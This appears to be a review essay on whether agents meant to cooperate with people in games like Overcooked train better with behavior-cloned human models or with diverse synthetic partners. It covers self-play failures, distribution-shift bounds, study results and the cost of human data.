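# Synthetic partner diversity versus human data in training agents to coordinate with people

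## The coordination problem and where human data can enter training

An artificial agent that works with people has to adapt its actions to partners it has never met. Researchers mostly study this problem in small cooperative video games where a person and an agent share a score. They usually train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it uses trial and error against a reward to improve its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation. This takes millions of time steps, more than volunteers can supply, so a program has to stand in for the human partner during training.

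Researchers disagree about where an agent's training partner should come from. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, fitted theirs to recordings of people playing. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, produced a varied set of artificial partners without using recordings in training. Methods that use recorded human behavior in training are human-anchored, and those that don't are human-free.

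### Why self-play fails when the payoff is shared

The cheapest stand-in for a human is the agent itself. In self-play an agent trains by playing copies of itself, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in this way. Both are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When such a game also hides nothing from the players, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, as the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In two-player games of this kind it has a further property, which *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) spells out: an equilibrium strategy secures at least the value of the game against any opponent whatever. It does not matter that the agent never met a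 human in training. (The guarantee belongs to the equilibrium and not to every network that self-play turns out. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that where the only equilibrium is a randomized one, naive self-play circles around it, and only the average over time converges.)

Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show what changes when the agent and the human share a payoff. In each tree, the agent moves left or right, and then the human moves left or right. In the competitive tree, the agent wants a high number and the human wants a low one. If the agent goes right, the human can go left for 3 or right for 7. The agent goes right expecting 3, because a competent human would leave it with less if it went left. If the human mistakenly goes right, the agent gets 7, so its wrong prediction leaves it four points better off than it expected.

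The other tree is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. The agent goes left because both players get 8 if the human then goes right. The human goes left instead, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. If the human errs with probability p, the agent's move is worth 8 − 7p on average. Training an agent only with a competent copy of itself in effect sets p to zero, so the agent has no chance to learn when a safer move would be better.

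Coordination can fail even when no agent makes a mistake. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two agents that meet face to face and must pass each other. There are two ways to pass, and each is a convention because it works if both agents follow it. Suppose a clean pass scores 1 and a collision scores 0. Self-play will settle on one convention and score 1. If separate training runs settle on either convention equally often, an agent from one run scores 0.5 on average with an agent from another. Every agent here plays an equilibrium, but the guarantee from the zero-sum case no longer holds. Conventions can also be much stranger. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

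An agent can safely ignore some differences between partners. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) give the example of a driver, who must know which side of the road others drive on but can ignore exactly how they accelerate.

Mixed teams of humans and agents have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the agents' individual skill, rather than good coordination, may explain those results. Both games are contests against another team, so a strong player helps its side even when it coordinates badly.

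Testing agents with partners from separate training runs, as in the passing example, is called cross-play. It is an easy way to check zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner never met in training and with no practice beforehand. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) defined zero-shot coordination more narrowly, requiring an agent to succeed only with other agents built for the same purpose. Strouse and colleagues also apply the term to human partners, and that broader sense is the relevant one for agents meant to work with people.

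### The kitchen

Most of the evidence comes from a single game. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial cooking game from 2016, because they found no existing environment designed to make coordination hard. Two cooks share a grid, and at each time step each cook moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or "interacts" with whatever it faces. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points. Carroll and colleagues' test games last 400 steps. Strouse and colleagues use a similar version with tomatoes instead of onions and games of 540 steps, and they count deliveries instead of points.

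An example from one kitchen shows how the second game tree arises. One soup is ready to deliver, and another pot still needs an onion. The human has a shorter path to the onions and the agent has a shorter path to the serving area, so the best plan is for the human to fill the pot while the agent delivers the soup. But the human is standing next to the dishes and probably means to deliver it. An agent that assumes a perfect partner still heads for its own dish dispenser, so nobody fills the pot.

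Five kitchen layouts have become standard, and each poses its own difficulty. In the *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) version of Forced Coordination, for instance, one cook can reach only the ingredients and plates, and the other only the pots and the drop-off point. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents by self-play in each layout and then paired them with one another. The table lists their average scores and the difficulty each layout poses.

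| Layout | What makes coordination hard | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | A small shared space in which the cooks easily collide | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs, so the pair must divide the work well | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must travel between opposite corners of a ring without blocking each other | 214 | 96 |
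| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a dish alone, so they need a joint plan | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | The efficient plan, passing onions over the counter instead of walking around it, is not obvious | 163 | 59 |

In the first two kitchens, independently trained agents play together as well as with their own copies, probably because few strategies score highly there. To find out what causes the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in the other three, Gessler and colleagues collected situations that arose when the ten agents met one another. They then let each agent begin its self-play games from those situations, without training two different agents together. Cross-play scores rose to 198 in Coordination Ring, 193 in Forced Coordination and 140 in Counter Circuit. They conclude that unfamiliar situations caused most of the gap and clashing conventions caused little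 of it. That seems right for Forced Coordination, where only 8 points of difference remained, but the remaining gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit leave a fair amount unexplained. People may also create situations that ten agents trained by one algorithm never do.

### What training tries to maximize

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, state the goal formally. Every human partner has a type z, which stands for that person's style, skill, reaction speed and so on, and plays a policy μ_z that depends on the type. The human population is a probability distribution D over types. Write V(π, μ_z) for the expected total reward when an agent with policy π plays with partner μ_z. (Liang and colleagues discount later rewards.) Training should find the policy that maximizes

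J(π) = E_{z∼D}[V(π, μ_z)],

the average return over partners drawn from D. With a single fixed partner this is an ordinary one-agent problem, because one can fold the partner's action probabilities into the rules by which the kitchen changes from step to step.

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected reward with a given partner or set of partners. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes the established method, which is to train a finite population of partners, freeze it, and then train a best response to partners drawn uniformly from it. In that paper, the agent's network has a memory so that the agent can infer from the play so far what kind of partner it has. Because it has to infer this, the agent may score lower with any one partner than a specialist for that partner would.

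Nobody knows D, so every method maximizes the average under some other distribution, D'. Human-free methods use a synthetic distribution, typically equal weights on a set of artificial partners. Human-anchored methods estimate D from data, and in the simplest case the estimate puts all the weight on one fitted model. This estimate is also a D', so the following argument applies to it equally.

Suppose all returns lie between 0 and V_max. Measure the distance between the two distributions by total variation,

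TV(D, D') = ½ Σ_z |D(z) − D'(z)|,

which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no partner in common. It is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Take any policy π, and write J_D and J_D' for its average return under each distribution. Moving that much probability changes the average most when it comes off partners with whom π earns nothing and goes to partners with whom π earns V_max, or the other way round. So J_D(π) and J_D'(π) differ by at most V_max·TV(D, D').

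Now let π_D be the best policy for D and π_D' the best for D'. Then

J_D(π_D) ≤ J_D'(π_D) + V_max·TV ≤ J_D'(π_D') + V_max·TV ≤ J_D(π_D') + 2·V_max·TV.

The outer steps follow from the result just derived, and the middle step holds because π_D' is by definition the best policy under D'. Training for the wrong distribution therefore lowers performance by at most 2·V_max·TV(D, D').

At a distance of 0.1, the loss is at most a fifth of V_max. If the most a pair could earn were ten soups, or 200 points, the agent would lose at most two soups, or 40 points. The loss can be that large. In the earlier example of two agents that must pass each other, the distance is 0.1 if 60% of people keep left and 40% keep right while the training population splits evenly. An agent that must commit before it sees what its partner does will score the same in training with either habit. It may therefore learn to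 keep right and succeed with 40% of people, when it could have succeeded with 60%. An agent with time to watch its partner first would lose much less.

The bound stops being useful once the distance reaches 0.5, because it then permits a loss of V_max, the most any policy can lose. When the distributions share no partners, the distance is 1 and the bound is twice V_max. This is the normal case, since no person plays exactly like any network in a training population or any model fitted to recordings of other people. Total variation over partners doesn't measure how similar two partners are, so it treats a near-copy of a real player as no closer to that player than a partner that moves at random.

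Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that if a new partner's action probabilities differ in total by less than ε from those of some training partner in every state, the agent's returns with the two differ by less than ε·T²·r/2, where T is the length of the game and r is the largest reward in one step. The bound holds even if the training partners and new partners do not overlap, but it is very loose for games of realistic length. With T = 400 and r = 20, the permitted difference is 1.6 million times ε, so for returns of about 200 points the bound is informative only if ε is below roughly 0.0001. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) contains a similar lemma, but it applies to people only if the training population is diverse and representative enough to come close to covering human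 behavior. Nobody knows in advance whether a given population meets that condition.

Both bounds describe the worst case, and actual results may be better. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) includes a game in which teammates that look different all require the same response, which is to move toward whichever rewarded square the teammate is heading for. Leaving some of those teammates out of training does no harm. In another of its tasks, each teammate collects objects in its own fixed order and the agent must follow the same order, so a response learned for one teammate doesn't work with another. The usefulness of artificial partners therefore depends on whether they require the same responses as people do, which a wide variety of partners doesn't guarantee.

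How often an agent trains with each partner matters, as well as which partners are in the population. Villin and colleagues kept one pool of artificial partners for a cooking game and changed only how often each combination came up in training. The agent averaged 151 points with new artificial partners when all combinations had equal weight, and 196 when the weights shifted toward the partners it did worst with. They ran three training seeds and no human players, so the experiment shows that the choice of weights can matter, but not which weights work best with people.

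### Where recordings of people can come in

Recorded human play, or live play with humans, can enter the work at five points.

1. It can supply the partner model. Behavior cloning (BC) is supervised learning of a policy that predicts the recorded player's action from the state. Carroll and colleagues place a cloned player in the kitchen and train the agent with it by reinforcement learning. The resulting agent is known as BCP, for behavioral cloning play, and other papers call it PPO-BC, PPO+BC or BR-BC.
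2. It can act as a prior on the agent's own policy. Observational self-play, for example, mixes imitation of recorded players with self-play, which steers the agent toward a convention that its future partners already follow. Carroll and colleagues chose against it because it assumes that those partners have settled into an equilibrium worth copying, and people often play suboptimally.
3. It can guide the sampling of partners. Liang and colleagues train a model that generates partners of many types, locate a small number of human games within its range of types, and draw more of the training partners from that region.
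4. It can inform model selection. Strouse and colleagues fitted a human proxy, a model of held-out human play that takes the place of people in tests, and used scores with it and with other unfamiliar agents to choose which agents to try on people.
5. It is the final test, when people play with the finished agent.

A method is human-anchored if it uses human data for partner models, policy priors or guided sampling, but not if it uses the data only for selection or testing. The phrase "without human data" in the title of Strouse and colleagues' paper therefore refers only to training. Selection still uses a little information about people, because a researcher who keeps the agent that does best with a human proxy has learned something from human play. An agent takes in far more over millions of steps with a cloned partner.

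### The point in dispute

In the two founding papers, Carroll et al. and Strouse et al. agree that agents trained by plain self-play coordinate poorly with people, and that play with people is the test that counts. They disagree about which partners to train with. Carroll et al. hypothesized that using human data or human models in training would significantly improve coordination. Strouse et al. held that the diversity of the training partners matters most. Their method, fictitious co-play (FCP), trains a best response to a population of independently trained self-play agents and their earlier checkpoints.

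The question is whether the best policy for some synthetic D' earns as much under the true D as the best policy for a D' estimated from recordings. If the two earn the same, the synthetic approach is preferable, because recordings cost money and can raise privacy concerns. One synthetic population that works in a game is enough to show that synthetic diversity suffices there, but a population that fails doesn't show that human data is indispensable, since a better one might have succeeded. The case for human data is strongest where a game allows many equally good conventions and people happen to use one of them, because a designer can't work out from the rules which one it is.

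## Training against a behavior-cloned human

BCP was the first method to use human recordings to train a cooperative agent for Overcooked, and later papers still use it as a baseline. A BCP agent trains with a model cloned from these recordings rather than with people, so its success with people depends on how closely the clone resembles them and how much that resemblance matters.

### From recordings to a trained agent

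Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing each of the five layouts and randomly split each layout's games in half. They fitted a cloned player to each half, using the first as the agent's training partner and the second as the human proxy. Since the halves share no games, an agent can't do well with the proxy just by exploiting quirks of the games used to fit its training partner.

To fit a clone, one breaks the recordings into pairs (s_i, a_i), where s_i is a situation and a_i is the action that the player took in it. The network gives a probability to each of the six possible actions, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

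L = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(a_i | s_i),

which falls as the network gives more probability to the actions people took.

Because they had only a handful of games per layout, Carroll and colleagues gave the clone 64 hand-made features of each situation instead of the raw kitchen grid. Most of these features give the position, relative to the player, of the other cook, the closest onion or dish, the serving area, or the nearest pot at each stage of filling and cooking. The clone's network is small, with two layers of 64 units. In preliminary experiments, cloning worked better than generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains an imitator until a second network can't distinguish its play from the recordings.

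The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made a clone take a random action once it had stayed in the same position for three steps. They trained five clones of each kind per layout and picked one of each by hand, choosing a test proxy that scored slightly higher than the training partner. They reasoned that a clone usually plays worse than the people it imitates, so a realistic test partner should be a little better than the training partner.

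The agent then learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The clone no longer changes, so its action probabilities become part of the kitchen's rules. If the state moves from s to s' with probability P(s' | s, a, b) when the agent does a and the clone does b, the agent faces the transition rule

P'(s' | s, a) = Σ_b π_BC(b | s) · P(s' | s, a, b).

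On most layouts, training with the clone from the outset went badly. A competent clone can deliver soups alone, so the agent earned reward before it had learned to cook, and it came to rely on the clone to do the work. Carroll and colleagues solved this by starting the agent in self-play and phasing in the clone. In Cramped Room, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 steps. The clone then steadily replaced self-play and was the only partner from 3 million steps on. Forced Coordination didn't need a self-play start because neither cook can earn anything there alone. On the other four layouts, a BCP agent probably gets much of its cooking skill from self-play, with the human data mainly affecting how it fits in with a partner.

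### Results with the proxy

In simulation, Carroll and colleagues compared BCP with plain self-play, population-based training (PBT), and the clone itself used as the agent. Their version of PBT trains three agents with one another and periodically replaces the worst with an altered copy of the best. Self-play and PBT agents scored very well with partners trained the same way. With the proxy, BCP outscored both, and the clone, which had never trained for reward, mostly scored in between.

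A low score with the proxy might only mean that the proxy plays poorly. To check, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy, the same partner it would have in the test. They call its score the "gold standard". It was lower than what two self-play agents earn together, which they attribute to the proxy's weak play. But self-play agents paired with the proxy scored well below the gold standard, and the proxy's weakness can't explain that shortfall, because the partner is the same in both cases. BCP closed part of the gap, and the rest reflects differences between the clone it trained with and the proxy, which were fitted to different games.

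The gold standard is only the best policy that PPO found, and PPO doesn't always find a good one. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent and the proxy together outscored a pair of self-play agents, which would be impossible if self-play had found the best joint plan.

Carroll and colleagues also tested planning programs, which find their moves by search instead of learning them. Planning was feasible on only two layouts. One planner computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took its first step, and replanned after seeing its partner's move. It did well with a copy of itself but much worse with the proxy, largely because it assumed that its partner would move without delay. Another planner had the proxy's actual policy and did better. When it had to use the training clone as its model of the proxy, though, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest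 of the game and earned little or nothing. Nothing broke the loop because all the players in these experiments chose their actions without randomness. A planner of this kind can therefore do worse with a slightly wrong model of its partner than with no model at all.

### Results with people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with only one type of agent. BCP scored higher than both self-play and PBT on three layouts and about the same as the better of them on the other two. An analysis of variance found a significant difference among the three agent types (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, BCP beat self-play (p = .01) and PBT (p < .01). On some layouts, people scored significantly higher with BCP than pairs of people had scored with each other.

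The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, some because the person did nothing or the game ended early, and others because the person mostly got in the agent's way. They suspected that these players, who knew their partner was an AI, were trying to find out what would break it. With the uncooperative games included, the result weakened to F(2,250) = 4.10, and BCP's advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The paper also gives p < .01 for that F value, but it works out at about .018. The 224 degrees of freedom show that the analysis treated each game, rather than each person, as a separate observation. Sixty people in three groups would leave only 57 degrees of freedom, and several games by the same person aren't independent evidence. The direction of the result is believable, but one study of this size can't establish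 how large the advantage is.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, perhaps partly because people learn during a game how to work around a rigid partner. In Cramped Room, self-play and PBT agents carrying a soup always took the same route to the serving area, even when a person was standing in the way, and people noticed and kept clear. The proxy can't learn, so tests with it probably exaggerate how badly self-play does with people. The two sets of results also come from slightly different agents, because Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

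Informal observations suggest what BCP had learned. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one, whereas BCP used both. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually went round in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. BCP kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to the pot, but when carrying onions it tended to follow whichever route the person had chosen.

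### Where a cloned partner misleads the agent

Most clones paired with themselves scored about as much as an average person on Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but they scored far less on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Carroll and colleagues think this is why BCP did less well on those two layouts, since it had trained with a partner quite unlike the people it met. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) attributes the 2019 proxy's limited ability to the quantity and quality of the human data, so it adds expert artificial partners to its tests.

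Clones also drift into unfamiliar states as small errors add up. The recordings contain only the situations that pairs of people reached, and one odd move can take a clone outside them, where its next move is even less reliable. If a clone has a 1% chance of leaving familiar situations at each step and never returns, the chance that it is still in familiar territory at the end of a 400-step game is 0.99^400, or about 2%. Real clones do sometimes recover, so the true figure should be higher.

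Reinforcement learning makes the drift worse because it reinforces any behavior that raises the score with this particular clone. If the clone happened to deliver soups faster whenever the agent crowded it against a counter, the agent would learn to crowd its partner, which real people would find annoying. As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggested having people play with the current agent from time to time, adding those games to the data and refitting the clone, which would require new human play each round.

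A clone also does not adapt to its partner, because it chooses each action from the current state alone and has no memory of what happened earlier in the game. A person who has bumped into the agent three times at the same corner may start going the other way, but a clone will go on as before. BCP therefore cannot learn in training that a partner can pick up its habits, and it can't make use of this ability in people.

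A single clone also covers only part of the range of human play. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), Yu, Gao and colleagues compared the 2019 recordings with games played by the 2019 clones on three layouts. For each game, they calculated each player's share of the onions the pair put in pots and of the soups the pair delivered. The clones' games covered only a narrow part of the range found in people's games.

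A behavior clone can predict each human choice as well as the current state allows and still rarely play like any of the people it was trained on. As a simplified case, suppose that half of the recorded players only cook, the other half only deliver, and each player chooses between the two jobs ten times in a game. A single clone fitted to all of them, with no memory of its own earlier choices, learns to cook with probability ½ each time. It will usually cook around five times, while every real player cooks either ten times or never. It will cook all ten times in only about one game in a thousand, and deliver all ten times just as rarely. An agent trained with this clone would therefore get almost no practice doing all the cooking, which it would need to do with a partner who only delivers.

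Yu and colleagues' comparison shows that fitting a model to human data isn't enough to reproduce the variety in the data. They measured only two aspects of play, though, and the comparison doesn't show how many points an agent loses because of the missing behavior.

### Attempts to build better human models

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training with several human models at once. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tried this on four new layouts. They fitted 20 clones to the same recordings, varying only the random seed, and gave the agent a network with memory.

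They judged the agents partly by average reward with 20 held-out partner models, half of them clones and half hand-built. They also wrote "unit tests", a term from software engineering for small checks on separate parts of a program. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right move is obvious. In one, the partner has stopped playing and the agent must deliver the soup itself. In another, the partner is determined to deliver a soup and the agent must get out of its way.

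Agents trained with 20 clones did better than agents trained with the best single clone, both on the unit tests and in average reward. All 20 clones came from the same pooled games, so they don't stand for 20 kinds of player. The benefit more likely comes from averaging out accidents of fitting: if one clone has a strange habit that the others lack, the agent gains little by relying on it. (Fitting a separate clone to each person would have captured real differences, but Knott and colleagues couldn't get enough play from each person.)

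Knott and colleagues also built "theory of mind" models by hand. Each model lists the tasks that need doing, chooses one and moves toward it. Adjustable settings control things such as how far ahead it plans, how often it pauses and whether it takes its partner into account. The researchers ran the unit tests on the partner models too. The table gives the average success rates of the best clones and of the hand-built models with the settings that best fitted human play.

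| Partner model | Unusual states | Awkward partners | Awkward partners that only memory can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best behavior-cloned model | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Best-fitting hand-built model | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The hand-built models were much more sensible players, but they weren't better training partners. Training with 20 hand-built models instead of one usually made no difference or lowered the agent's results, and every population of only hand-built models produced significantly worse results than 20 clones or an equal mixture of both types. Knott and colleagues suspect that the hand-built models differed so much from one another that the agent couldn't learn to play with all of them, and they think a larger network or longer training might help. None of their trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. They didn't run a full study with people because human play varied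 so much in early trials that they would have needed a huge sample to detect any difference.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, tried to improve the clone itself. A new network initially chooses actions more or less at random, so it has to learn everything from the human data, including how to make soup. But people play much closer to the optimum than to chance. Yang and colleagues therefore trained an agent by self-play, copied its weights into the clone and then fitted the clone to the human data. This way, the clone uses the scarce recordings only to learn how people fall short of optimal play.

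They gave the clone a harder task than Carroll and colleagues had. It had to work across about 10^13 small kitchens, using the full game state of 910 numbers and no hand-made features. They used a simulated human in place of real people and recorded it playing one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens. They fitted the simulated human's settings to real play or chose them by hand.

A clone trained in the ordinary way delivered no soups in any of the five test kitchens. Clones that started from self-play weights scored much closer to the simulated human, yet their cross-entropy loss was almost the same. The explanation is that people wait on about 55% of steps, because the game runs faster than they can play. A model that always predicted "wait" would be right more than half the time but would never pick up an onion. A low loss therefore doesn't show that a clone is a usable partner.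 This also weakens an argument by Carroll and colleagues, who found in 2019 that clones predicted people's moves much better than self-play agents did, and took this as the reason for BCP's success. Self-play agents have little reason to wait, so a model that had learned only how slow people are might also have predicted people's moves better than they did.

Agents trained with the improved clones earned the most with the simulated human in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by a slim margin. Agents trained with the ordinary clone did worse than agents trained by self-play. So human data can make an agent worse if the model fitted to it is bad enough. Yang and colleagues conclude that, without a good human model, assuming an optimal partner works well in Overcooked. No real people took part, and the same simulated human supplied the data and served as the test partner.

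Researchers still use the 2019 recipe despite these problems. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) fits clones with two layers of 64 units to the 2019 recordings and uses the held-out ones to evaluate its agents. Other recent work tries to overcome particular weaknesses of cloning. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) presents a form of imitation that can be steered toward different styles of play with verbal descriptions. In its Cramped Room example, a sentence about grabbing onions quickly and putting speed before precision remains the closest description from step 100 to step 400. A clone without memory lacks a style that lasts for a whole game, though training an agent with a partner that matches a description does not guarantee that the agent will do better with people. *NestRL* (2026) proposes a way to train agents for mutual adaptation,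 which is impossible with fixed clones, and uses kitchens where neither cook can finish a recipe alone.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) replaces the single fixed partner with a generative model that can simulate many. An adversary searches this model for partners that expose the agent's current weaknesses. Knott and colleagues had doubted that adversarial training could work in a cooperative game, since an adversary could stand at the serving area and block every delivery. The generative model avoids this problem because it can produce only partners that cooperate. In live games with people, the resulting agent did better than five earlier methods. However, the method changes both the partner model and how training chooses partners, so the result doesn't isolate the value of a better human model.

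### Whether the partner must be human or only erratic

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their results. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with a clone encounters a wider variety of situations. Perhaps this variety alone makes BCP robust, in which case a clumsy artificial partner would work just as well and the human recordings would be unnecessary.

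They thought this unlikely, for two reasons. PBT is supposed to produce more robust agents than self-play, yet PBT agents failed with the proxy in the same way. The planner that assumed an optimal partner also did badly with the proxy, even though a planner can compute a move from any state and so shouldn't be affected by unfamiliar ones. They acknowledged that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of states, perhaps by training one agent on many layouts, might still recover most of the lost performance.

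The argument from PBT is weak, because three agents that periodically replace one another with altered copies are unlikely to offer much variety. The argument from planning is better, because it shows that an agent can cope with every state and still coordinate badly if it relies on its partner to play perfectly. But training with an erratic partner would also teach an agent not to do this. The planning result therefore counts against an explanation based on states alone, but leaves open whether the unreliable partner has to resemble a person.

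In one experiment, Knott and colleagues started training games from situations taken from human recordings and left the partners unchanged. The agents generally did better on the unit tests, so a wider range of states does make agents more robust. Average reward, however, stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with hand-built models. The hand-built populations were more varied than the clones but made worse training partners, which suggests that variety isn't the only benefit of a clone. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the hand-built models also imitated human habits such as pausing and may have been too hard to learn from.

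A direct test would add random actions to a self-play agent until it was as unpredictable as a clone, train one agent with this noisy partner and another with the clone, and compare the two trained agents in games with people. E3T, which uses no human data, comes fairly close to the first half of this test by training an agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with a random one. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), E3T outscored the other baselines, including a best response to a population of artificial partners, but lost to the paper's new method. E3T also has a component that predicts what the partner will do, so its success may not be due to the randomness.

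*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) presents a method that exposes an agent to a range of deliberately suboptimal artificial partners. In games with real players, this led to fewer collisions and smoother coordination. An agent can therefore learn some of what a clone teaches from flawed partners made without human recordings. The 2019 study couldn't show how much more an agent gains when those partners resemble humans, because every erratic partner in it was a clone of human players.

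## What human play costs to collect and whom it represents

Recording people may cost more than the improvement is worth, even if an agent can learn something from a model that imitates a person that it can't learn from an erratic artificial partner. Strouse and colleagues call collecting human data "onerous and expensive" and offer their method as a way to avoid it. They don't give a price, but they and other researchers report enough about their recordings to estimate one.

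### How much play researchers have recorded

The Overcooked recordings are few. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses a far larger set of 147,621 Hanabi games, gathered from the online play site hanab.live. Hanabi players see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. Liang and colleagues recorded games on Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version of Counter Circuit that they designed, which has tomatoes as well as onions and in which a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup.

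| Source | Game | Recorded games | Length of a game | Who played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Overcooked, five layouts | 76 after filtering (Cramped Room 16, Asymmetric Advantages 17, Coordination Ring 16, Forced Coordination 12, Counter Circuit 15) | About 1,200 steps | Mechanical Turk workers |
| Strouse and colleagues | Overcooked, five layouts | 25 (5 per layout) | 1,200 steps | Not stated |
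| Liang and colleagues | Overcooked, Multi-strategy Counter | 38 | About 400 steps | Not stated |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | Hanabi | 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three, of which 3,079 are public | 66 moves with two players and 58 with three, on average | Members of the hanab.live community |

Some published counts are hard to compare because they count steps differently. Strouse and colleagues report 12,000 steps per layout for their clones and 18,000 for the 2019 clones, but the first figure counts each player's actions separately, while the second counts each moment of play once. Counted the second way, their clones had 6,000 steps. The BCP agent that they compared with FCP therefore relied on a third as much human play per layout as the 2019 clones, not two thirds. Their clones still followed the 2019 pattern, playing well on three layouts and poorly on Forced Coordination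 and Counter Circuit.

Liang and colleagues describe human datasets of 20 to 50 games and report collecting 38 on the new layout, but an appendix mentions only 11 games available for training on that layout, compared with 37 for Counter Circuit. They don't explain the difference. The appendix discusses early experiments whose results they mark as outdated, so they may have recorded more games later.

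### What the recordings would cost

The costs below are estimates calculated from pay and playing speed, not figures the researchers reported. They assume pay of $19.46 an hour, the average rate in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a 2026 study that tested agents with 73 people. They also assume that the recorded human games ran at the same speed as the later games with agents, which was 300 steps a minute for Strouse and colleagues and about 400 for the other two groups.

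Strouse and colleagues' 25 games of 1,200 steps each total 30,000 steps, or 100 minutes of play. With two players per game, that is about 3.3 person-hours. In their test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games, for a total of 38 person-hours of play.

| Human play | Person-hours | Cost at $19.46 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues: recordings on one new layout | 1.3 | $25 |
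| Strouse and colleagues: recordings on five layouts | 3.3 | $65 |
| Carroll and colleagues: recordings on five layouts, after filtering | 7.6 | $148 |
| Strouse and colleagues: test of the finished agents | 38 | $739 |

These figures cover only time spent playing. Participants in Strouse and colleagues' test also read instructions, practiced and answered questions, so a session took 31.2 minutes on average. Each person earned $4.00 plus an average bonus of $6.74, or about $1,220 in total for 114 people. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, people played for 12 minutes in a session of about 30. With similar overheads, Strouse and colleagues' recordings would have cost roughly $100 to $160 instead of $65.

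Some sessions are also wasted. That study collected data from 119 people, then dropped the games of inactive players and the survey answers of people who failed trap questions. The degrees of freedom in its statistical tests imply that about 86 people remained in the score analysis and 64 in the survey analysis, assuming the researchers used the standard form of the test.

The estimates also omit recruitment, platform fees, ethics review and the engineering needed to run a game in a browser. Pairs are harder to record because two strangers must be online at the same time, and one may have to wait. For a small study, this work probably costs far more than the players do. But much of it is necessary even for an agent trained without human data, because researchers still have to test the agent with people. Strouse and colleagues built their own system for the test, wrote a tutorial and obtained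 a favorable ethics opinion.

Human data for these five kitchens isn't expensive, though it may be onerous to collect. The test used more than eleven times as much human play as the recordings contain. A method that trains without human data saves less than the $65 the recordings cost, because half of them went into the human proxy that Strouse and colleagues used to choose among their agents. Only the other half, worth about $32, trained the BCP agent.

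Artificial partners also cost money. Strouse and colleagues report training 32 of them, each on one graphics processor for at least three days, which comes to at least 2,304 processor-hours before the final agent's training begins. The whole population would cost under $65 only if processor time cost less than three cents an hour.

Other researchers can also reuse recordings for free, as the 2026 study does with the 2019 ones. But as a result, one small group of people has come to represent everyone in this benchmark. The 76 recordings could come from as few as 17 pairs if each pair played all five layouts, as Carroll and colleagues' description of the playing order suggests.

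### Why the cost grows

A clone fitted to one kitchen is of little use in another, so each new layout needs its own recordings. At the average number of games that Carroll and colleagues kept, one layout costs about $30 in playing time. The 2026 study tests its agents on 100 extra layouts, and recording people on all of them would cost about $3,000, which is affordable. But the study trains its agents on layouts that a program generates, and nobody can record people on every kitchen the program might produce. Human data would have to come from a sample of kitchens, and the clone would have to generalize to the rest.

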